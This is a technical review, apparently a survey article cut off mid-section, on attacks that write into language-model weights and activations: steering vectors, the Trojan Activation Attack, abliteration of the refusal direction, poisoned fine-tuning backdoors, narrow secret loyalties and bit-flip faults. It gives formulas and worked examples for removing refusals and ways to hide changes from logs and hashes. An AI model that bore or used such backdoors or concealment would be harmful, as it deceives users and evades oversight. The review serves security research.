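# Security risks of writing into a language model's activations and weights: open-weight models, malicious adapters and compromised inference servers

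## What can be written to, and who can write to it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The output depends on the text and on the model's weights. These are stored numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and used every time the model runs. Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it.

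The familiar attacks on language models use text, such as a prompt worded to get around a refusal or an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads. Someone who can change a model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs, can change its behaviour without altering the prompt. Write access is the ability to make such changes, as opposed to only reading the numbers or sending prompts. Evidence about it comes from laboratory demonstrations, flaws in deployed software and observed attacks, and it is easy to mistake a demonstration for an observed attack.

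### The path of one token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation in a way that helps identify where an outsider could intervene.

The model first looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and takes out a row of $d$ numbers. This row is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer while it runs. Each layer then updates it in two steps. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

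$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The attention block, Attn, combines information from the current token and earlier ones, whose hidden states make up the matrix $X_{\le i}$. It multiplies the current hidden state by one weight matrix to get a query, and every hidden state in $X_{\le i}$ by two others to get a key and a value for each token. It then outputs a weighted sum of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query. The feed-forward block, FFN, works on one token at a time. Its first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state, and its second supplies a vector for each pattern detected.

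Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows. A serving engine (software such as vLLM or SGLang that runs a model and answers requests) therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which the model reads for each new token.

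An outsider could insert numbers into a model's computation at several points. The model uses its weights at every step, so a change to them can affect every conversation, though it may make almost no difference on most inputs. An adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small file of weight changes that a user applies on top of a base model. Loading one amounts to writing to the weights, even though the base model's file doesn't change.

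The model computes hidden states afresh for each token, so anyone who wants to alter them must do so during each run. In activation steering, software adds a chosen vector, called the steering vector, to the hidden states to push behaviour in a chosen direction. This can work because, leaving normalisation steps aside, the final scores are the unembedding of the sum of everything the model's components have added, as Ferrando and colleagues show. A foreign vector $v$ added at a middle layer therefore contributes $vW_U$ to the scores directly. Every later layer also takes it as input, and nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes it from a vector that an earlier layer added.

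Entries in the KV cache remain there after the step that produced them, so one altered entry can influence the rest of a reply. The prompt on the user's screen and in the provider's log looks the same.

The output distribution is the last and crudest point of entry. Whoever controls the serving engine can raise the score of any token, or discard the reply and send another, without knowing anything about the model's interior. Attackers may still target hidden states or weights for two reasons. First, many attackers do not control the serving engine. The publisher of a file never touches the victim's server, and an attacker who shares hardware with the victim may be able to corrupt only a few bits. Second, an attacker who substitutes text has to decide what text to send, whereas a model that has been changed internally composes fluent, relevant replies that favour the attacker's aims.

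### Removing safeguards from one's own copy, and altering someone else's

The US standards institute NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In it Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use the term "model control" for the ability to change a model's parameters, and they attach two very different attacks to it. Fine-tuning circumvention is further training that strips out refusals or other safety behaviour. It serves what they call misuse enablement, getting round restrictions that the model's owner imposed. Model poisoning, when it takes the form of a maliciously built model that others adopt, can serve an integrity violation, in which the system produces output that suits the attacker while its users go on relying on it. (Model control, so defined, stops at the parameters. Writes to the hidden states or cache of a running model fall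 outside the definition.)

People who modify their own models and attackers who modify someone else's often use the same mathematics. For example, either can suppress an open-weight model's refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space that separates the prompts the model refuses from those it answers. Someone who does this to a model they run at home knows about the change, so they don't need to disguise it and don't care if the model fails every safety test. Any harm falls on other people. An attacker who wants to pass the altered model off as the original has to get it to a person who trusts it and keep the change from being noticed, which usually means preserving normal behaviour on everything the victim is likely to check. This second case is the main subject here. An experiment on a researcher's own copy can prove that a write has a certain effect, but it doesn't test whether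 an attacker could have delivered it.

An early threat model, in Wang and Shu's *Trojan Activation Attack* (2024), does not distinguish between hosting a compromised model and distributing it. The attacker takes an open model, lacks the budget to fine-tune it, adds steering vectors at inference and then offers the model through a web service, an application or a sharing platform. Wang and Shu argue that this works better than a malicious prompt, which the attacker would have to hide from users. The advantage looks slight for a hosted service, where the operator can already prepend instructions that users do not see, but it matters more when the victim runs the model and can read the full prompt.

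### Who has access

The table sorts attackers by the access they start with. An attacker may move between rows. For example, someone who steals a publisher's account can do whatever the publisher could.

| Attacker | What they can write | How long the change lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a model or adapter | Weights, in full or as an adapter | As long as anyone keeps using the file; it may survive further training | The file itself, which a user can inspect and compare with a clean original if one exists |
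| Publisher of a steering file | A vector that the user's own software adds to hidden states | As long as the user loads the file | A small file of numbers; the model's weights still match their checksum |
| Intruder or insider on the inference server | Weights on disk and in memory, hidden states, KV cache, output | From a single request to the next clean reinstallation | Altered files and access logs, unless the intruder can edit the logs; changes made only in memory vanish on restart |
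| Hosting provider | All of the above, and the choice of which model runs | As long as the provider likes | By default only the outputs; attestation, a signed hardware report of the software running, can reveal more |
| Tenant sharing the hardware | Scattered bits of weights or KV cache in memory, if the hardware has a suitable flaw | Weights: until the next reload from disk. Cache: until the engine discards the entry | Files on disk stay intact; the machine may record memory errors |
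| Ordinary user with prompts only | Nothing inside the model; only text, and sometimes sampling settings | The conversation, or as long as the application keeps the text | The prompt, in the provider's log |

Prompts belong in the table mainly as a baseline. A user's words shape the hidden states only through vectors that the model computes from its weights. Some services also let users adjust the randomness of sampling or the scores of particular tokens, which Vassilev and colleagues count as part of query access in their taxonomy. A customer who can upload training examples to a fine-tuning service has more access, and the same taxonomy lists public fine-tuning interfaces as a source of model control. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly uses duration to separate attacks that change the data sent to a model from attacks on its parameters,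 whose effects persist.

An attacker who publishes a model or adapter needs the least access to the victim's systems, because the victim installs the change voluntarily. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a workflow in which a developer downloads a model from a public registry, connects it to tools and deploys it without checking its behaviour. A checksum does not replace that check, because it only confirms that the file matches an expected value, and the two will match if the attacker supplied both. An adapter arrives as a separate component that a user can examine or remove, but once someone has merged it into the base weights, there may be nothing separate left to remove.

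People inside an organisation start from a stronger position than most intruders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that engineers who train models handle the weights directly, while senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. They consider model swaps a serious concern: an attacker trains a compromised model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. They rank direct edits to weights lower, because such edits leave forensic signatures that a developer can spot against its saved checkpoints and loss curves, and they put poisoned training data first. (Poisoning reaches the weights at one remove, since the attacker supplies text and the developer's own training run does the writing.)

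That ranking suits a developer who has the full training history, which a person who downloads a model from a hub lacks. The example edits in *AI Integrity* are also crude, setting weights to zero or adding random noise, and targeted edits can be far smaller. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters in 332 seconds, and the altered model then produced a short planted marker when given the right input. On eight fixed reference prompts, its top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are weak evidence that an edit is undetectable, and comparison with the clean original revealed a large outlier in the weights, so the forensic argument holds where a trusted original is available.

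Less is certain about the lower rows. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) assumes an adversarial inference provider that can obtain both the KV cache and the weights and wants to recover users' prompts. *CloakLM* (2026) considers weight theft by co-tenants, by a malicious processor on the same internal network and by people with physical access to the machine. Attackers in these positions can read, but read access does not by itself let them write.

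Two papers consider attackers who write through hardware faults. In *CacheTrap* (2025), the attacker flips bits in the KV cache, and in *Invisible Hands* (2025), the flips corrupt a deployed model during inference. Both assume the attacker knows only the model's architecture, which is usually public, and has neither its weights nor its training data. The attacker therefore needs little knowledge of the model, but must still be able to target a memory fault. Rowhammer is the best-known technique for causing such faults from software. According to the NIST glossary, it requires the attacker to control a process on the same machine as the victim's model.

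### What an attacker may plant

Someone's access to a model determines where they can change it. How the change affects the model's behavior is a separate question, and people often use the word "backdoor" too broadly to describe these effects.

The simplest thing to plant is a general disposition, a shift in how the model behaves across a wide range of inputs. The model might refuse less, praise a government or get facts wrong more often. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call the shift "safety alignment drift" when it affects safety behaviour. They include unintended drift, since harmless training data can also weaken refusals. A disposition is visible all the time. Banerjee and Aarne therefore regard systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion, since evaluators can find it by asking about politics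 repeatedly. They add that people disagree about which answers are neutral, so finding a slant may not settle whether anyone planted it.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. Li and colleagues list long text templates, themes, cues in another language and continuous vectors among the triggers that researchers have used, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. The same write can both plant a backdoor and shift the model's general disposition.

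Studies of planted behaviour usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the intended behaviour appears. This rate depends heavily on who or what judges the output. Tanveer counts a success only when the complete target sequence occurs somewhere in one generated continuation. Other studies use a second language model to judge whether a reply shows the behaviour, which allows for varied wording but introduces that model's mistakes. A successful output also may not lead to a successful action. As Tanveer points out, the surrounding software may still reject a backdoored model's well-formed request to run a tool.

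An attacker's most ambitious aim is to give the model a goal that it pursues across situations. Banerjee and Aarne describe "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a model schemes for the attacker without any trigger and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. They think these may differ from backdoors less in how they are planted than in how capable the model is, and they judge that current models lack the necessary awareness and agency. This judgement is not based on measurement, and it is slightly at odds with research they cite in which current systems hid their intentions from developers.

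In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 60,237 synthetic conversations. The model learned to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit one particular politician. It learned to refuse in similar conversations that lacked this condition or involved another politician. On new conversations, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the cases where it should, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. Another language model judged the responses. It agreed with hand labels on 45 of 50 samples, and all five errors were false positives, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

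The refusal examples did much to keep the backdoor from activating when it shouldn't. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained without them, it activated in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and 19% of those about other politicians. A conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger needed much less training data, reaching roughly 100% activation with fewer than 1,000 samples under matched conditions.

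Lamerton and Roger place their models on a spectrum between the fixed-trigger backdoor and the full secret loyalty. The word "narrow" in their title matters because the behaviour still depends on a condition, although a kind of situation is a far more flexible condition than a password. The tests measure whether the model urges on a user who has already brought up the right subject. A model with a goal of its own would look for ways to help the politician while writing code or summarising the news, and these results do not show that anyone has planted such a goal.

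## Adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs

Researchers developed activation steering to control a model without retraining it. Developers now use it, for example, to make replies more truthful or to keep them in a fixed format. Like a developer, an attacker needs a vector and code that adds it to the hidden states during each run.

### Making, adding and removing a direction

The usual recipe for a steering vector starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used version, each pair is a multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. Software runs the model on both and records the hidden state at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The vector is the average difference, which Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls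 of Steering Vectors*, write as:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\big[h(p,y_+) - h(p,y_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is a question, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two answers, and $D$ is the set of pairs. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any one question. If the texts don't come in pairs, one can subtract the mean hidden state of one set from the mean of the other. To steer the model, software then replaces the hidden state $h$ at the chosen layer with

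$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way.

It is also possible to remove a direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the product $h\cdot\hat r$ measures how far the hidden state extends along it, and subtracting that much leaves nothing:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a model's mean hidden state is $(3, 5, 2)$ on harmful prompts and $(0, 1, 2)$ on harmless ones. The difference is $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection onto $\hat r$ is 5.8 for the harmful mean and 0.8 for the harmless mean, with a midpoint of 3.3. A new harmful request produces $h = (2, 4, 1)$, whose projection is $0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 4 = 4.4$, on the harmful side of the midpoint.

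Adding $r$ with $\alpha = -0.5$ gives $(0.5, 2, 1)$, which reads 1.9 and so looks harmless. Projection gives $(2,4,1) - 4.4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (-0.64, 0.48, 1)$, which reads 0. The two operations treat ordinary prompts differently. The addition lowers every reading by 2.5, so the average harmless prompt drops from 0.8 to −1.7, well outside its usual range. Projection takes only 0.8 away from it. (A real model has no explicit threshold at 3.3. Its later layers do something more complicated with the hidden state, which is why researchers have to measure the effect on behaviour.)

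### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They subtracted the mean hidden state on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones to get a candidate direction for each layer, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. As *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, removing the direction makes a model comply and adding it makes the model refuse. According to *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a larger push along the refusal vector raises the chance of refusal on arbitrary inputs. An intruder could therefore use the vector to make a service either unsafe or useless.

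The word "single" in the title is probably too strong. In 2025, Wollschläger et al. and Pan et al. (both cited by Li, Fastowski et al.) argued that refusal depends on several directions. An attacker may need only one that works well enough, so a defender who monitors one direction could miss an attack along another.

### The Trojan Activation Attack

In work first circulated in 2023, Wang and Shu turned steering into an attack procedure for several kinds of bad behaviour. The attack is meant to work whatever the user types.

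The procedure takes the behaviour to imitate from a second "teacher" model, usually a version of the target that has had no safety training. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the teacher could be Llama2-7b, the model from which Meta made the chat version. The vector is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same prompts.

The attacker then has to decide where to add it. Wang and Shu pick the layer $l$ at which the two sets of activations, $a_+$ from the target and $a_-$ from the teacher, differ most:

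$$l^* = \arg\max_{l} D_{JS}(a_+\,\|\,a_-)$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which normally measures the distance between probability distributions. They search only the middle layers, which they found the most effective. They choose a range of strengths by hand and try values within it to find the best balance between the attack's score and perplexity, a standard measure of fluency. A vector that is too weak barely changes the model's behaviour, and one that is too strong makes the text incoherent.

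They tested four targets on two chat models. The table gives the results before and after steering for prompts that ask for an open-ended reply.

| Target (test set) | Measure | Llama2-7b-Chat | Vicuna-7b-V1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Answers both true and informative | 65.5% → 55.3% | 29.4% → 25.2% |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxic replies | 2.7% → 83.0% | 35.3% → 94.4% |
| Bias (BOLD) | Mean sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
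| Harmfulness (AdvBench) | Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% → 48.3% | 81.9% → 1.7% |

The effect on toxicity was large and the effect on truthfulness modest. The bias figures are hard to interpret, because a lower average means that replies became more negative overall, which isn't the same as treating groups unequally. Wang and Shu do report that some gaps between groups widened, including the difference between Llama 2's sentiment towards Judaism and Islam, which grew from 0.14 to 0.30. Results also depended on the format of the prompt. When the prompt offered a choice between two answers, toxic replies from Vicuna rose only from 12.9% to 20.6%.

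The vector did not clearly outperform attacks through text. GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that breaks a model's refusals when added to a request, cut Llama 2's refusals to 16%, compared with 48.3% for the vector. On Vicuna the two were about equal, at 2.0% for GCG and 1.7% for the vector. The vector's advantage is that an attacker can make it once and use it on every prompt, whereas Wang and Shu estimate that GCG takes about three hours for a single prompt. They give conflicting times for making the vector for a 7-billion-parameter model, about four and a half minutes in their table and an hour and a half in their text, so it is unclear how long this takes.

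A reply counted as a refusal on AdvBench if it contained certain key phrases. A model can avoid those phrases and still give the user nothing useful. For example, Wang and Shu describe a steered model that agreed to write code for spam emails but then wrote poor code.

### Vectors that nobody designed to cause harm

Wang and Shu built their vectors to do damage. More recent experiments suggest that a vector can weaken refusals without any such design.

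In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added each of 1,000 random vectors in turn to the hidden states of models given 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Another language model judged the replies, counting incoherent text as safe. Llama3-8B complied in 17% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 10%. The paper's first version reported that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. The detailed figures from the first version should be read with some caution, because the 17% for Llama3-8B falls outside that range.

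The researchers used very large vectors, scaling each to between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of a hidden state, and the 17% for Llama3-8B came from the top of that range. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including the refusal direction, so one twice as long as the hidden state may break refusals mostly by disrupting the computation in general.

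That explanation doesn't account for all the results. The average of 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request it would otherwise refuse was about four times as effective on new requests as a single random vector. In Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. Averaging cancels what the vectors don't share, so the successful ones must have had some useful component in common. The method failed on at least one model, Qwen2.5-32B, where compliance fell.

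Korznikov and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden states as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. Of 1,000 features, 668 broke refusals on at least five of the 100 requests. The most harmful, labelled "brand identity", broke 49. In the first version of the paper, they claimed that such features did 2 to 4 percentage points more harm than random vectors, but in the conference abstract they call the harm "comparable". In a small case study, they used the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service at its default settings, and they report that Llama3.1-8B then complied with two harmful requests. This shows a weakness in a deployed product, but the researchers steered only their own requests and did not affect other customers.

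Steering by a well-meaning developer can also help an attacker who has no write access. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The developer adds a vector to improve the service, and the attacker can only send prompts. They tested two vectors. One was made from 100 harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing openings, and it reduced refusals. The other encouraged output in JSON, a common data format.

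Without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was too small to justify this, since refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%. The compliance vector was made to suppress refusals, so its effect on harmful requests is not very surprising. The JSON vector is more informative because it has nothing to do with safety, yet it raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%. With CoP, an automated jailbreak that rewrites the request until it succeeds, Llama-2's rate was 77% unsteered, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the reply, which usually determine whether the model refuses or answers.

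The three-number example shows how a formatting vector could do this. Take $v = (-1, 0, 3)$, which points mostly along the third axis, where the refusal direction has no component. Adding it with $\alpha = 2$ turns the harmful request's hidden state from $(2, 4, 1)$ into $(0, 4, 7)$. The reading along $\hat r$ falls from 4.4 to 3.2, just below the midpoint, because the vector has a small negative component along the refusal direction.

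Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured this overlap using vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the vectors on JailbreakBench with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Without a jailbreak, the shift was usually under 15 points. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised the success rate of one of the jailbreaks, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. There was no such relation in the smallest model, Qwen 3B.

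If the overlap causes the harm, removing it should help. The researchers used the projection formula on the steering vector itself:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

This shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Since the correlation was very strong but the remedy was weak, the results suggest that overlap with one direction is partly a marker for something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may involve other directions that the formula doesn't change, and later layers may recreate the part it removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports the first explanation. It argues that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector can be separated, but that doing so reliably requires looking beyond any single known direction.

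Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering in the Shadows* that the model's own computation amplifies small, well-aimed changes to the hidden states as it generates a reply. In their experiments, an attack built on this amplification shifted hallucination, sycophancy and other traits in several open-weight models while keeping the text coherent.

The people running these experiments supplied all of the vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) considers users who build their own vectors from poisoned data that someone else supplied, which belongs with attacks through shared steering files.

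### Where steering falls short

In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, harmful compliance rose with the vector's strength up to a point, then fell as the output lost coherence. The best setting varied between models and layers, so an attacker has to search for it again with each new model.

A plain steering vector also acts on every input. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that a vector aligned with the refusal direction made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests, which ordinary customers would notice. An attacker could avoid this by adding code that applies the vector only under some condition. Lee and colleagues developed such conditional steering in 2025 as a legitimate tool for controlling refusals. If the condition were rare enough, this would be a backdoor whose trigger is in the serving code rather than the model.

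When the code stops adding the vector, new conversations return to normal, since the weights never changed. A conversation already under way may not recover at once, because the steered text is still in the context and the KV cache may still hold keys and values computed from steered hidden states. An attacker who wants the effect to survive a restart has to keep the code in place or build the vector into the weights.

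Whether steering can give a model a goal is a different matter. Nearly all the evidence above comes from single replies, scored for refusal, toxicity, sentiment or truth, so what it shows is a change of disposition. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes a broader claim. Emergent misalignment is the name for cases in which a narrow intervention leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Even that would fall short of a goal, because a model can behave badly across many subjects without working towards any particular end. (Whether a model can notice that someone has injected a vector is a question for the testing of models.)

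### Why not change the prompt or swap the model?

Someone who can add a vector to a running model usually controls the software that serves it. They could more easily insert a hidden instruction into every prompt or load a different model. This is a serious objection to treating steering as a separate threat.

The objection is mostly right about effectiveness. GCG beat the Trojan vector on Llama 2, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on whether steering has any real advantage over simple prompting. For many purposes, an attacker would do better with a well-written instruction, which can also specify things that a single vector probably can't, such as the name of a product to recommend.

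Concealment is where steering can have an edge, and how much of one depends on what the operator checks.

| Change | Prompt log | Hash of the weights | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Shows it, if the log records the full text that reaches the model | Matches | The model may repeat the instruction to a user |
| Different model | Looks normal | Differs, if someone hashes the weights actually loaded | Changes in speed, memory use or style |
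| Steering vector added at runtime | Looks normal | Matches | Altered serving code, an extra file, or changed behaviour |
| Optimised input | Shows the added text | Matches | The text may be gibberish |

A steering vector is the only one of these attacks that leaves no trace in either the logs or the hashes, even when the operator keeps both properly. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in 7-billion-parameter models, a vector stored at 16 bits per number takes up only 8 kilobytes. Wang and Shu suggest a checker to confirm that a deployed model is clean and contains no additional files. The checker would also have to cover the serving code, because the vector could be stored there as an ordinary list of numbers. Steering loses most of its advantage when the operator already verifies that code, and an attacker has little reason to use it when the operator checks neither logs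 nor hashes.

The last row of the table comes from research on whether text can produce the same internal changes as a vector. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, adapted GCG for this purpose. The original method looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words. Akar's version looks for a suffix $s$ that, added to a prompt $x$, reproduces the activations that a steering vector would have caused:

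$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big\|a_{\ell,p}(x\,\|\,s) - t_{\ell,p}\big\|^2$$

Here $t_{\ell,p}$ is the steered activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $a_{\ell,p}$ is the activation the suffix produces. The positions are those of the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. The search requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can enter the finished suffix as ordinary text.

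For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the suffixes succeeded on 87% of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 90% for the vector itself. On three other small models, the suffixes succeeded on 97% to 100% of the prompts.

Suppressing refusals was harder. A classifier that checks for harmful content judged the suffixes successful on 27% of 22 requests for Gemma-2-2B and 41% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 5% to 14% for the four models without a suffix. The vector succeeded on 50% of requests for Gemma, about twice the suffix's rate. Ordinary GCG was less successful than Akar's method on Gemma (14%) but more successful on Qwen (50%). Small differences between these figures mean little because there were so few requests and most runs used a single random seed.

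When Akar counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the suffixes scored 91% on both models. Wang and Shu used the same kind of measure for their AdvBench results, so although steering cut Vicuna's refusals to 1.7%, the model may have given harmful help in far fewer than the other 98.3% of replies.

The thesis partly supports the objection, because someone without write access to a running model can still reach some of the same internal states through text. However, that text appears in the prompt log, and an attack on refusals may not work on another model. Akar optimised one suffix on 22 harmful requests at once, and it succeeded on 45.5% of them with Gemma-2-2B and on none with the larger Gemma-2-9B.

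## Making the change permanent in the weights

An attacker who changes a model's weights can publish the altered file and does not have to keep code on the server, as an attacker steering a running model must. The altered model behaves the same way on any machine that loads it, survives restarts and runs on ordinary serving software. But Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta* that the publisher of a poisoned model cannot choose the victim or the software around the model, so whatever they planted has to work unattended.

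A weight change is easier to detect in one respect, because it alters the hash of the weights. Checking the hash only helps a victim who meant to download a known original. Public hubs also carry many fine-tuned variants, whose hashes differ from the base model's even when no one has tampered with them.

### Abliteration

Steering can remove the refusal direction by subtracting it from each hidden state during the run. Abliteration makes the same subtraction once, in the weights. Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, presented it as a way to uncensor a model without retraining, and credited the underlying finding to Arditi and colleagues. If $W$ is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

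$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat r^{\top}$ gives zero, because $\hat r^{\top}\hat r = 1$. The edited matrix therefore can't write anything along $\hat r$, whatever its input. With $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, as in the earlier example, a column $(5, 0, 1)$ has a reading of 3. The edit changes it to $(3.2, -2.4, 1)$, whose reading is 0.

People mostly make this change to models they run themselves. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024, and described software that can abliterate a model in minutes. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) examines terrorists' misuse of abliterated models.

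Abliteration changes a model's behavior in a lasting way that is easy to detect. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, used it to remove the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B as a comparison for their own attack. The share of ordinary harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.4% to 82.0%. The model kept only 56.0% of its average score on three general benchmarks, although the versions that people share may be less damaged. Any routine safety test would expose such a model, so an attacker who wants to pass a model off as safe needs a change that stays dormant most of the time.

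### Training on poisoned examples

The established way to make a change conditional is to train the model on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues set out the general form. Let $D$ be a set of inputs $x$ paired with desired outputs $y$, and let $S$ be the part of it that the attacker picks for poisoning. A function $\tau$ inserts the trigger into the input, and a function $\pi$ replaces the output with the attacker's:

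$$D_p = \{(\tau(x),\,\pi(y)) : (x,y)\in S\}$$

The attacker then trains the model on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned data $D_p$ together. The clean examples preserve normal behaviour, and the poisoned ones train the model to produce the new output when the trigger appears.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model endorses users' mistakes when the phrase is present, but its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%. A tester would have to guess the phrase to find the behaviour.

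Researchers have used very different amounts of poisoned data. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University needed ten examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code that outsiders could take over. The article says the model did this "reliably" but gives no success rate. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones.

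At the other extreme, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes 125,000 poisoned examples for each subject area, designed to teach a tool-using model to leak its users' data. Much of the difference in number comes from the attack's more demanding aim. The examples cover 50 triggers, with 2,500 examples for each. The triggers come from the subject's ordinary vocabulary, so a user could set one off without the attacker doing anything further.

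A trigger can be something other than a word or phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE's account of its own test, the trigger is the codebase that a file comes from, so a defender looking for a suspicious string would not find one.

Fine-tuning can also damage the model. When Yin and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3-8B this way, its score on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 48.8%. But its safety scores improved, so someone choosing between the original and backdoored models on safety alone would have picked the backdoored one. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the share of harmful answers when the trigger was absent fell from 33.1% to 1.8%.

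### Editing a layer as if it were a memory

Direct editing avoids training on many examples. It relies on a particular reading of the feed-forward block, whose first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and whose second supplies a vector for each. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, describes this as a memory: the list of pattern strengths, $k$, is a key, and the second matrix, $W$, retrieves the value $Wk$. (These are different from the attention keys and values in the KV cache.)

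The evidence that facts are stored in such places comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 with their editing method ROME. They ran a model on a sentence it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the words "The Space Needle", which made the right answer unlikely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the clean run, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did much to bring the answer back. Later attention blocks seemed to carry the information to the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL, and Trodet saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, though he illustrates it with a single fact.

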